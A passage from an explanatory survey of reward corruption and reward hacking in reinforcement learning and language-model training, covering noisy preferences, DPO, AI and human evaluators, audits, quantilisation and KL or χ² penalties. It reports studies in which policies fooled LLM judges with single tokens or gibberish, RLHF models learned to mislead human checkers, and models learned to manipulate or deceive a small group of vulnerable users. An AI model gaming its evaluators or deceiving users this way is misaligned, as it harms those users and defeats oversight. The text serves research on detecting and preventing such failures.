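Mistakes that follow a pattern can also do less harm than random ones. In another test, Li and colleagues had a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compare images of a cart balancing a pole. It chose wrongly 45.8 percent of the time, almost as often as a coin toss. The cart still learned to balance the pole fairly well, with a final reward of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of labels was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, where choosing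 the worse one does little harm. On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to push a ball into a goal, neither kind of label was good enough.

None of these patterns was designed to favour one kind of behaviour, such as writing long answers. The experiments therefore show how hard it is to find mistakes that depend on the comparison, but they provide little evidence of how much a policy would exploit a consistent bias.

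### Training on fixed comparisons

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the recorded comparisons without a separate reward model, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. The policy generates no answers during this training, so it can't find an evaluator's faults by trial and error.

Random mistakes then have much the same effect as in classification. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied DPO and related methods over a limited number of training steps. They prove that the trained model can still tell preferred from rejected answers almost perfectly on new pairs at any flip rate up to

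½ − (a constant × √(log N / N))

where N is the number of comparisons and the constant depends on how distinct the preferred and rejected cases are. The tolerable rate approaches one half as N grows, as Angluin and Laird found for labels in 1988. The proof assumes that the model's internal representations of the two kinds of case form two clusters, which the paper supports with measurements on Llama-3.1-8B.

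Experiments on language models show a similar pattern. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024) compared models on two tasks before and after training. When less than 30 percent of the preferences were wrong, raising that share by 10 percentage points lowered performance by less than 10 points. Above 40 percent, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the models when 45 percent of the preferences were wrong, but made them worse at 50 percent. Three types of noise did about equal damage at the same rate, unlike the patterned mistakes in the robot experiments.

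In *CompassDPO* (2026), randomly flipping up to 30 percent of the labels in a set of safety comparisons made every method tested worse, and ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips. Standard corrections slowed the decline without stopping it. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that all labels are equally likely to be wrong and estimate a separate flip probability for each comparison from features that affect how hard it is to judge.

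Correcting real labels can also help. *RLTHF* (2025) reports that a model's labels differed from the human labels for 25 percent of HH-RLHF, a widely used set of comparisons, and 20 percent of TL;DR, a set of summaries. DPO improved a model more after the researchers reversed the human labels in these cases, so the reversals probably corrected more mistakes than they introduced.

Fixed comparisons do not remove a bias in the labels, however. If DPO fits its data perfectly, it arrives at the same policy as training against a reward model with a KL penalty, so with β = 0.1 a 55 percent preference for the longer answer still becomes 88 percent. Like an offline agent, a DPO policy learns from fixed data but chooses its own answers once it is in use, so it can write answers that no comparison covered. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found overoptimisation with methods of this kind too, in *Scaling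 Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024).

### AI judges on fixed answers and in training

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, partly because rule-based verifiers reject many correct answers. In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular rule-based verifiers for mathematics. More than 99 percent of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct, but on average they accepted only 86 percent of the correct answers. They missed more correct answers when a stronger model had written them.

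The researchers therefore added a small language model to judge the answers the rules had rejected, and fine-tuned a version of this judge for the task. On a fixed set of rejected answers, fine-tuning raised the judge's precision (the share of accepted answers that were right) from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall (the share of right answers it accepted) from 0.49 to 0.62.

The fine-tuned judge was more accurate but worked worse in training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and regularly had GPT-4o, a stronger model, grade a sample of its answers. With the rules alone or with the original judge, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward jumped after about 450 steps but GPT-4o's grades did not, and the policy's accuracy collapsed. The policy had learned to write a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish.

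A developer who had stopped each run at its best score would not have seen this failure. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the policy peaked at 55.1 with the rules alone, 58.3 with the original judge and 58.1 with the fine-tuned one.

Huang and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of deceptive answer on a range of judges. Answers that opened with a claim to be correct fooled the original judge 21.7 percent of the time and the fine-tuned one 35.0 percent. Two other judges both had a precision of 0.90 on ordinary answers, but a false explanation of why the answer was right fooled one of them 28.5 percent of the time and the other 1.1 percent. The more robust judge gave its verdict without reasoning first. Accuracy on ordinary answers therefore does little to predict how a judge will respond to the answers that a policy may discover.

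Very simple answers can fool larger judges too. Gupta and Joshi report results from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, in which Zhao and colleagues gave judges answers consisting only of a symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 percent of these empty answers, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8 percent and GPT-4o accepted 14.6 percent. When a policy was trained against a judge with this weakness, 94 percent of its outputs became just "Thought Process:". Researchers had not planted this phrase, unlike the trigger words in the arithmetic experiments.

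Whether a policy finds such a weakness depends partly on chance. According to Gupta and Joshi, *AdvJudge-Zero* reports ten training runs on MATH problems that differed only in random seed, with a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which they settled on within about 170 steps. A developer who trained only once would have had an even chance of seeing no problem.

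The same researchers searched for words that their judges would wrongly accept and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. Over ten runs, this cut the average number of false positives in training from 655 to 42, and it prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused on two datasets. A new search still found words that the improved judges wrongly accepted between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. The policy in these runs did not find them, but a longer run or a different policy might.

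A judge's accuracy still matters to some extent. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, training with judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. Accuracy can also fall as the policy changes. When a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria, 39 percent of the criteria it newly credited early in training were credited wrongly, and this share later rose to 65 percent. A strong judge showed no such trend. But judges without the list still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of the prompts, which suggests that the list itself was a poor measure of quality.

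The judge that researchers use as their standard may also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with judges that reason before deciding learned to fool the stronger judge that represented the true reward. These policies also won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark. A high score from a second judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy did not exploit the first. The same caution applies to the gold reward models and to GPT-4o's grades, although Huang and colleagues had people check 200 of the GPT-4o grades and found close agreement.

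A model can act as its own judge if the answer it gives most often counts as correct. In one study in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, only 37 percent of these majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most of them differed from the majority answer, even when it was wrong, and correctly earned no reward. This protection disappears as training makes the answers more alike. In a run from another study, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

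### People as evaluators

People can mistake a convincing answer for a right one. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. The human labels were wrong, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have rewarded this behavior.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the text questions and 18.3 points for the programming problems. If people accepted right answers as often as before, Youden's index for their verdicts fell by 0.24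 and 0.18.

The time limits make these figures hard to apply elsewhere. An expert with an afternoon to test a program would catch mistakes that people miss in ten minutes. But labellers with thousands of answers to compare are also short of time, and longer checks cost more. The result is most relevant when evaluators have much less time than they need to check an answer properly.

A policy can also learn to treat some evaluators differently from others. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on simulated users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users who rewarded them for it. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to recognise them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

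As with wrong answer keys, the policy doesn't choose where it meets these errors, so faulty feedback from 2 percent of users lowers the average reward by at most 4 percent of the maximum. Nearly all the harm falls on the vulnerable users, so the average is misleading and a test on typical users would probably miss the harm. The share of faulty feedback could also grow if people who enjoy being flattered use the system more than others.

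Language models played the users in this experiment, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The result shows that a model can learn to identify and target a small group of evaluators if their messages distinguish them from other users. It doesn't show how many real users would reward manipulation or how easily a model could identify them. Real users might notice the manipulation and stop rewarding it, or leave. Williams and colleagues tried using AI judges to filter manipulative replies out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of manipulation.

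## What lets an agent tell true reward from corrupt reward

Wrong answers that a verifier accepts earn the same reward as right ones. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of a whole training run, such as checking for sudden jumps in reward, is guaranteed to detect these hacks without some other source of information about correctness.

### The limits of a verifier's record

The record in their proof contains every question, answer and verdict, as well as the model's parameters and gradients at every step. It leaves out only information about correctness from sources other than the verifier. The verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer.

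Suppose a model can answer a programming question with three different programs, and the verifier accepts two of them. These verdicts fit several accounts of which programs are correct:

| | Verdict | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | Accepted | Correct | Correct | Wrong |
| Program B | Accepted | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Program C | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

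Training runs identically in all three cases. Given the same initial parameters and random choices, the model writes the same program. The verifier then returns the same verdict, which leads to the same update, and this repeats at every later step. The record therefore cannot depend on which case is true.

This makes it impossible to guarantee that hacks will be detected (Proposition 4.1). A monitor that checks the record for hacks will raise an alarm equally often in case 1, which has no hacks, and in case 2, which does. If it catches hacks 90 percent of the time in case 2, it also raises a false alarm 90 percent of the time in case 1.

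An agent that knows hacks exist can rule out case 1, but it can't tell which accepted programs are wrong (Proposition 4.2). Any guess about program A is right in one of cases 2 and 3 and wrong in the other. The agent's error rates in the two cases therefore add up to 100 percent, so at least one is 50 percent or more.

A developer would not need to identify the hacks if some adjustment to training made them rarer without making right answers less common. Proposition 4.3 shows that no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee this. In case 2, the update must make program B less likely but not program A. Case 3 requires the reverse, so no single update works in both cases. The result also covers a KL penalty, which contains no information about which accepted answers should become less likely.

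Moya and colleagues illustrated this by simulating two groups of accepted answers, either of which could be the hacks. They penalised the model for being in a region where small parameter changes strongly affect the reward. Training succeeded if it reduced the hacks and preserved the right answers. Without the penalty, it succeeded at every recorded time if the first group was the hacks, and at none if the second group was. With the strongest penalty, it succeeded at no recorded time in the first case and at less than a quarter of them in the second. No penalty setting worked for both cases at once.

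The mirror-image argument of Everitt and colleagues also pairs environments that look the same but require opposite behaviour. It reverses the true reward of every state, whereas Moya and colleagues reverse only the labels of accepted answers. In their setup, rejections remain reliable, so the model can still learn to avoid program C. But if it writes program A with probability x and program B otherwise, its accuracy is x in case 2 and 1 − x in case 3. It therefore loses at least half of the achievable reward in one of the two cases, the same worst-case loss as in the shower and kitchen example.

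These results rule out a guarantee that covers every case, but a monitor may still succeed on a particular task. A reviewer who notices that program B just lists the expected outputs of the tests can rule out case 3. This relies on knowledge of programming, which more verdicts from the same verifier would not provide.

### Learning about a state from elsewhere

In the house robot's case, the missing information could come from another room. Everitt and colleagues formalise this as a CRMDP with decoupled feedback. In each state s, the agent receives the name of a randomly chosen state s′ and an observed reward for s′. The observed reward is blank if the agent can't learn about s′ from s. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case where every observed reward is blank except the one for the agent's own state.

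In this model, corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives a reading. Readings about any state may be wrong if the agent receives them in a corrupt state, but every reading it receives in other states is either correct or blank. As before, at most q states are corrupt, and the designer may know that some states are safe.

For example, two rooms might each have a true reward of 0 or 1, with at most one room corrupt. In room 1, the agent reads a reward of 0 for room 1, and in room 2, it reads a reward of 1 for room 2. With decoupled feedback, it also reads each room's reward from the other room, and these readings match the first two. The table shows how many rooms would have to be corrupt for each pair of true rewards to fit the readings.

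| True rewards of rooms 1 and 2 | Each room read only from inside | Both rooms read from both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary agent can rule out only the last row, because the first three require at most one corrupt room. With decoupled feedback, the agent can rule out every row but the first, because the others require false readings from both rooms.

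This works with two rooms because their readings agree. If they disagreed, the agent could not tell which room to believe. Theorem 19 gives a condition that is enough in general. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, it can get readings from

- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states.

In the second case, the correct readings always outnumber the false ones, so the agent can identify the true reward by majority vote. With one corrupt state, three sources are enough.

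The agent must also be able to reach every state. In the proof, it moves at random until it has collected all the readings, and the bound on how long this takes is finite but very loose. For a grid of 25 tiles with five actions, the bound is about 8 × 10¹⁶ steps, though an agent could finish far sooner.

Under the same conditions, if an agent treats reward as evidence, its regret per step falls to zero in the long run (Theorem 20), instead of staying near its maximum as in Theorem 16.

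### Which ways of learning meet the condition

Ordinary reinforcement learning fails the condition because each state's only source of readings is the state itself. One source is more than 2q only if q is zero. If q is larger, the condition holds only if every state is safe.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers the reward from a person's actions, is a borderline case. A person's choice shows which of the nearby states they prefer, so the agent gets evidence about states other than its own. But each state may be observable from only a few neighbours, possibly no more than 2q.

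Everitt and colleagues give an example with two rooms. When the agent is in room 2, it always sees the person choose the action that usually leads to room 2, yet half the time the person ends up in room 1. Perhaps the person wants to stay in room 2 and the action is unreliable, or perhaps room 2 distorts the agent's view and the person is trying to reach room 1 with an action that works half the time. Both explanations predict the same observations, and room 1 provides no evidence about which is right.

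If the agent thinks faults are unlikely, it concludes that the person prefers room 2, so it stays there. If the person actually prefers room 1, the agent's regret is as high as possible. Everitt and colleagues note that this example is more contrived than the shower example, so these agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Two other methods, learning values from stories and from careful human evaluations, can meet the condition more easily. Stories can tell an agent about almost any situation, and the agent can hear them in many different places. It can receive the evaluations in a laboratory that its designers have made safe. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining several sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents' judgements.

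These arguments apply to faulty sensors. If the stories themselves present the wrong behaviour as good, or the human evaluator is mistaken about showers, the errors depend on what the evaluator is judging. The agent will then receive the same false information in every room, so moving to another one doesn't help.

### Taking one action and asking about another

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues proposed a related scheme called decoupled approval. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and requests a rating of the other.

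Suppose the house robot is equally likely to choose the shower, where the true reward is 0, or the kitchen, where it is 0.8. Ordinary training would favour the shower because the robot falsely reads the reward there as 1.

With decoupled approval, the robot's sensor still fails whenever the robot takes the shower, but it then reports 1 whichever action the robot asked about. Since the robot takes the shower half the time, the kitchen's average rating is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.9, while the shower's is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. Training now favours the kitchen. If the robot takes the shower with probability s, the kitchen's average rating is higher by 0.8 × (1 − s), and this gap grows as the robot learns to avoid the shower.

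The false ratings weaken the signal but don't reverse it, as with random errors when J is positive. This holds only if the fault affects both questions alike. A tampered sensor that gave high ratings only to showers would still mislead the robot.

### Several evaluators with the same blind spot

When one verifier program scores a language model's answers, the agent has no independent verdict to compare with the program's. A developer can use several evaluators and take a majority vote, much as people who label data ask several annotators to label the same photograph.

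Suppose each evaluator is wrong 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. A majority of three is then wrong 10.4 percent of the time, and a majority of nine 2 percent. The majority vote in Theorem 19 works whichever q states are corrupt and however their errors are related, but it requires a strict limit on how many sources can be wrong about the same state.

Evaluators with similar training may break both assumptions. Suppose all nine are fooled by the same 10 percent of answers, and on the rest each is wrong independently one time in nine. Each evaluator is still wrong 20 percent of the time, but the majority is now wrong 10.1 percent of the time, about as often as with three independent evaluators. Adding more such evaluators could never bring this below 10 percent.

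A standard formula expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of evaluators and r is the correlation between the errors of any two. In the example, r is about 0.44, so the nine evaluators have the averaging power of about two independent ones.

Even this figure may be too optimistic once a policy trains on the vote. Answers that fool all nine evaluators make up 10 percent of the developer's sample, but the policy can learn to give such answers to every question. The evaluators' agreement would then no longer be good evidence that an answer is right. An evaluator that is less accurate on average but makes different mistakes may be more useful than a tenth one like the others.

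### Structure in the rewards

An agent can use knowledge of how true rewards vary instead of a second source. Mancuso and colleagues assume that the true rewards of two states differ by no more than the distance between them. They also assume that at least one state is uncorrupted and that corruption is "spiky", meaning that each corrupt state violates the distance rule more severely when compared with only the uncorrupted states than any uncorrupted state does when compared with all states. Severity can be the number of violations or their total size.

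Suppose five states lie in a row, each 0.1 from the next, with these observed rewards:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

State 2 breaks the rule with all four other states, while each of them breaks it only with state 2. The algorithm therefore marks state 2 as corrupt, finds no more violations and stops. Proposition 1 in the paper proves that the algorithm identifies exactly the corrupt states whenever the assumptions hold.

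The distance rule also limits the true reward of state 2. State 3 has a reward of 0.6 and is 0.1 away, so state 2's true reward must be at least 0.5. State 1 has a reward of 0.5 and is also 0.1 away, so state 2's true reward can be at most 0.6. The agent replaces the false reward of 1 with the lower limit, 0.5, and continues learning. If some optimal policy avoids all corrupt states, any policy that is optimal under these replacement rewards is also optimal under the true ones (Proposition 3).

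That condition failed in the second grid that Mancuso and colleagues tested, where the best route crossed corrupt tiles. The agent still learned this route because it remained the best after the algorithm replaced the false rewards. In these tests, the agents checked only the states they had visited in each batch of attempts. In theory, this requires the corruption to stand out along every possible route.

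Like a majority vote, the method fails if too many false rewards agree. Suppose states 2, 3 and 4 all show a false reward of 1, while states 1 and 5 correctly show 0.5. Each correct state breaks the rule with three others, while each state with a false reward breaks it with only two, so the algorithm marks states 1 and 5 as corrupt and keeps the three false rewards.

If the agent could ask a supervisor for the true reward of a state, the upper and lower limits would help it choose which state to ask about. An agent that plans with the upper limits can lose at most as much reward as the sum of the gaps between the upper and lower limits along the worst route that looks optimal to it. Mancuso and colleagues suggest asking about the state whose true reward, once known, would reduce this bound most, but they did not test the idea.

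### How often to use a trusted verifier

Egashira and colleagues point out that a perfect verifier is often impossible to build or takes too many resources to use in training. If one exists but is resource-intensive, a developer could use it for some training steps and a verifier that needs fewer resources for the rest.

The earlier example, with three possible answers and a hack that starts out twice as common as the right answer, shows roughly how often the developer would need the perfect verifier. If the perfect verifier scores a share ρ of the steps, the right answer earns 1 on average and the hack earns 1 − ρ. By the same equations, the hack initially gains on the right answer unless ρ is above about 39 percent. The hack would therefore spread at first if the developer used the perfect verifier in every tenth step, but not if they used it in every second step.

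The right answer has the higher average reward even when ρ is small, so it eventually recovers in this idealised setting. In practice, the model may stop producing right answers before then, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

This makes a collapse harder to repair than a plateau. Egashira and colleagues sampled four answers per question. If all questions were equally hard, introducing a perfect verifier at the end of training would give their Qwen model something to learn from on about 81 percent of questions after the plateau with "Certainly", but on only about 2 percent after the collapse with "python". The trusted verifier may therefore have little effect if a developer waits for a visible collapse before using it.

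### Auditing accepted answers

A trusted evaluator can also check individual answers. Moya and colleagues call such a check an audit if it reveals whether an accepted answer is correct. In the example with three programs, auditing program A would rule out either case 2 or case 3.

The simplest way to use audits is to add a correction to each update that makes the hacks they reveal less likely. The model's accuracy is its acceptance rate minus its hack rate, so if the audits reveal every hack and the correction has a weight of 1, this is equivalent to training on the true reward. At other weights, the correction may also make right answers less likely, because the same parameters affect both.

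The projected audit correction leaves out the part of the audit correction that would change how fast acceptance grows, so any probability it takes from hacks goes to right answers. Suppose the next update would raise acceptance by 2 percentage points, with hacks gaining 3 points and right answers losing 1. If the projected correction takes 5 points from hacks, hacks lose 2 points and right answers gain 4, so acceptance still rises by 2 points.

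Theorem 5.1 states that hacks become rarer and right answers more common whenever the correction takes more from hacks than the verifier's rewards add. In the example, the correction has to take more than 3 points. If the correction also stays strong enough throughout training, the share of accepted answers that are hacks, q, has an upper limit:

q at time t ≤ e^(−st) × q at the start + D/(4s) × (1 − e^(−st))

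Here s measures the strength of the correction, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacks from the verifier's rewards. If s = 1 and D = 0.4, the limit settles at 10 percent, and doubling s halves it. As long as the rewards keep pushing towards hacks, the theorem does not guarantee that the hacks disappear.

The theorem assumes exact gradients, a verifier that never rejects correct answers, and audits that cover every hack the model might write. The projection can remove the whole correction if the only way to reduce hacks is to reduce acceptance.

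Moya and colleagues tested the method on the task where Qwen2-0.5B had learned to copy a misleading hint. Before reinforcement learning, 30.5 percent of the model's answers were right and 39.1 percent were hacks. The table shows the results on new questions after 20 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Accepted answers audited | Right answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | None | 2.2 percent | 97.2 percent |
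| Simple correction | All | 98.4 percent | 1.2 percent |
| Projected correction | All | 97.2 percent | 1.7 percent |
| Simple correction | Half | 97.2 percent | 1.9 percent |
| Projected correction | Half | 93.9 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Simple correction | A quarter | 96.1 percent | 3.4 percent |
| Projected correction | A quarter | 95.2 percent | 4.4 percent |

The audits made far more difference than the projection. With all accepted answers audited, the projected correction got 85.0 percent of a separate set of questions right after five rounds, compared with 65.6 percent for the simple correction, but the simple correction had caught up by the end. With the projected correction, auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them.

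When the researchers audited only a quarter of the accepted answers, they chose them at random and gave each hack they found four times the weight. On average, this produces the same correction as auditing every accepted answer, although individual updates vary more. It works because every accepted answer has some chance of being audited. In a simulation with a small neural network, they instead audited the same set of answers throughout, and the final rate of hacks remained high when that set was small.

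Random audits during training also avoid the problem with testing a verifier only beforehand, because they measure the verifier's errors on the answers the policy is currently producing. A random audit of 72 accepted answers has about an even chance of including a hack that makes up 1 percent of accepted answers, and will almost certainly include it if it spreads to 10 percent.

This experiment was an easy test of auditing because the task was small, hacks were common from the start, and a program could tell with certainty whether an answer was right. The theorem does not cover auditors who make systematic mistakes. If the auditor accepts the same hacks as the verifier, the audits provide no evidence against those hacks, and the argument from indistinguishable cases applies again. People with a few minutes to check a long program could easily accept those hacks too, especially if earlier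 training has taught the model to convince them.

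## Limiting how hard the agent optimises the observed reward

A designer who has no trusted evaluator can still limit how far the agent pursues the observed reward. One way is quantilisation, which means choosing at random among high-scoring options. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop. Her research institute, MIRI, announced the paper in *New paper* (2015), which gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market and whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash.

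### Choosing at random among good states

Everitt and colleagues adapted the idea to CRMDPs. Their agent moves at random until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

Suppose there are n states, none of them known to be safe, and at most q are corrupt. As in Theorem 16, the agent can stay anywhere, and at most a share δ of the states have a reward below δ. At least (1 − δ)n states therefore reach the threshold. In the worst case, q of these are corrupt with a true reward of 0, and the others have a true reward of at least δ. So

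average true reward ≥ δ × (1 − q/((1 − δ)n))

A higher threshold raises the first factor but leaves fewer honest states to choose from. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √(q/n), which gives Theorem 23:

regret per step ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/n))²

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.97. At least 32 states reach it, so the agent picks the corrupt one at most about 3 percent of the time, and its regret is at most 0.06 per step. With two corrupt states, its regret is at most 0.09, whereas the agents in Theorem 16 can have a regret of 0.999. In the visit-ratio bound, k falls from 1,000 to about 32.

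A classifier still has a better guarantee. Its worst-case loss is about twice the share of wrong labels, while the limit on the agent's regret is about twice the square root of the share of corrupt states. If a quarter of the states are corrupt, the regret can be as high as 0.75.

The paper explains the condition on good states as one about true rewards, but the proof counts states with a high observed reward. The difference could matter, because a corrupt state may have a high true reward and a low observed one. But each such state uses up one of the q corruptions, leaving one fewer to make a bad state look good. If there are h such states, at least (1 − δ)n − h good states and at most q − h bad ones reach the threshold. The share of good states among them is then never lower than in the proof, so the bound holds if either the true or the observed rewards meet the condition.

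### When random choice helps

Quantilisation helps when the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers, as in the shower and the boat race. If corruption were unrelated to observed reward, the state with the highest observed reward would be no more likely to be corrupt than any other, and an agent that randomly chose a lower-scoring state would only lose reward.

Everitt and colleagues compare quantilisation, in which the agent chooses at random among high-reward states, to randomised Quicksort. Quicksort is a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow on a few. Shuffling the list first makes a slow run unlikely, even if an adversary chose the list.

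Softmax and epsilon-greedy (which takes a random action now and then) are common ways of randomising, but they don't give the same protection because they choose among actions, not states. Suppose one of the house robot's 100 actions leads to the kitchen, where the true and observed rewards are both 0.9, and the other 99 lead to the shower. Even a completely random action leads to the shower 99 percent of the time, for a regret of about 0.89 per step, compared with 0.45 for a robot that chooses evenly between the two rooms.

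### The grid experiment

Everitt and colleagues also tested quantilising agents on their grid of 25 tiles, where the corrupt tile looks slightly better than the goal tiles. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs. The last column shows what an agent would earn by choosing uniformly at random among all the tiles above the threshold.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
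|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the agent did about as well as it would have by choosing evenly. Individual runs varied widely because an agent that settles on one tile earns either about 0.9 on a goal tile or nothing on the corrupt tile.

The results with one goal tile are harder to explain. Empty tiles have a reward of 0.1, so the same two tiles reach all three thresholds, and the agent should have picked the goal about half the time. At δ = 0.8, the value the theory recommends when one tile in 25 is corrupt, the agent picked the goal far less often than that. The paper does not explain why. The theorem gives no guarantee here, because most tiles have a low reward.

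Many agents can't stay in one state and have to move between several to collect reward. Choosing at random among high-scoring policies could then fail, because many of them may get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general version of the agent therefore looks for separate groups of states, each of which supplies the reward for one policy. It picks a state at random from all the groups and follows the policy for that state's group.

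Everitt and colleagues admit that this version is impractical, because the agent has to estimate the value of every policy that assigns a fixed action to each state. On the small grid, with five actions, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ such policies. The guarantee also weakens when the agent spends much of its time travelling between rewarding states. They speculate that in the boat race, a quantilising agent might need to give up only about 20 percent of its observed reward to choose among many winning routes.

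### Staying close to a reference policy

A language model can't try every possible answer and then choose among the best. Developers instead use penalties, such as the KL penalty, that keep the new policy close to a reference policy. Let w be the number of times as often the new policy reaches a state or writes an answer as the reference policy does. Two common measures of distance average this ratio over the new policy's visits in different ways:

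KL divergence = average of log w

χ² (chi-squared) divergence = average of w − 1

Suppose the reference model writes some phrase in one answer in 100,000, and the new policy writes it in 1 percent of answers. The KL divergence is about 0.06 and the χ² divergence about 10. If the phrase were 1,000 times rarer under the reference model, the KL divergence would be only 0.13, but the χ² divergence would be about 10,000. A χ² penalty therefore discourages behaviour that is very rare under the reference model much more strongly than a KL penalty does. The square of the coverage coefficient in the earlier bound on reward models equals the χ² divergence plus 1, so a χ² penalty also limits that coefficient.

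Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee for this penalty, assuming that the observed and true rewards have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true reward is high when total travel time is low, and the observed reward is the average speed. The two rewards are correlated in ordinary traffic. But cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramp, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars behind them never moved.

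For any policy that goes only where the reference policy sometimes goes, Theorem 5.1 states that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (observed gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Each gain is the average improvement in a reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The proof puts both rewards on this scale and defines the error as the observed reward minus r times the true reward. Under the reference policy, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, switching to the new policy changes the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so the observed gain exceeds r times the true gain by at most this amount.

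If r is 0.8 and the χ² divergence is 1, the amount subtracted from the observed gain is 0.6. An observed gain of 0.9 then guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. An observed gain of 0.5 does not guarantee any improvement, because the bound is negative.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed what the penalty compares. The usual penalty in RLHF compares how two policies choose their next action, but small differences in action can lead to very different states. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step led to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee an improvement, so they penalise differences in how often each policy takes each action in each state. They estimate this difference by training a network to tell which policy a state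 and action came from. For a model that writes a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

| Task | No penalty | Reference policy | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
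| Insulin (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

Training without a penalty ended in disaster, which every penalty prevented. Penalising visits made a large difference in the insulin and tomato tasks, but in RLHF the advantage of χ² over KL was smaller than the variation between runs. It also mattered what the penalty counted. In the traffic task, an agent trained with a χ² penalty on visits to states alone scored −2.18, hardly better than the reference policy.

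These figures use the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward in each case. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to guess the weight. The theorem's formula for the weight requires r, which also depends on the true reward.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) replaces the penalty with a search for the policy that has the best worst-case performance across all true rewards with the assumed correlation to the observed reward. This method also depends on the reference policy, because the correlation does not limit rewards in states that the reference policy never visits.

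### When reward errors are very large

A KL penalty can fail if a few answers receive enormous false rewards. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that some policy then has an arbitrarily high average observed reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

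For example, a policy can raise its average observed reward by at least 10 if a fraction 10/t of its answers have rewards above t. The table compares a heavy tail, where the reference policy's probability of a reward above t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where that probability is e^(−t).

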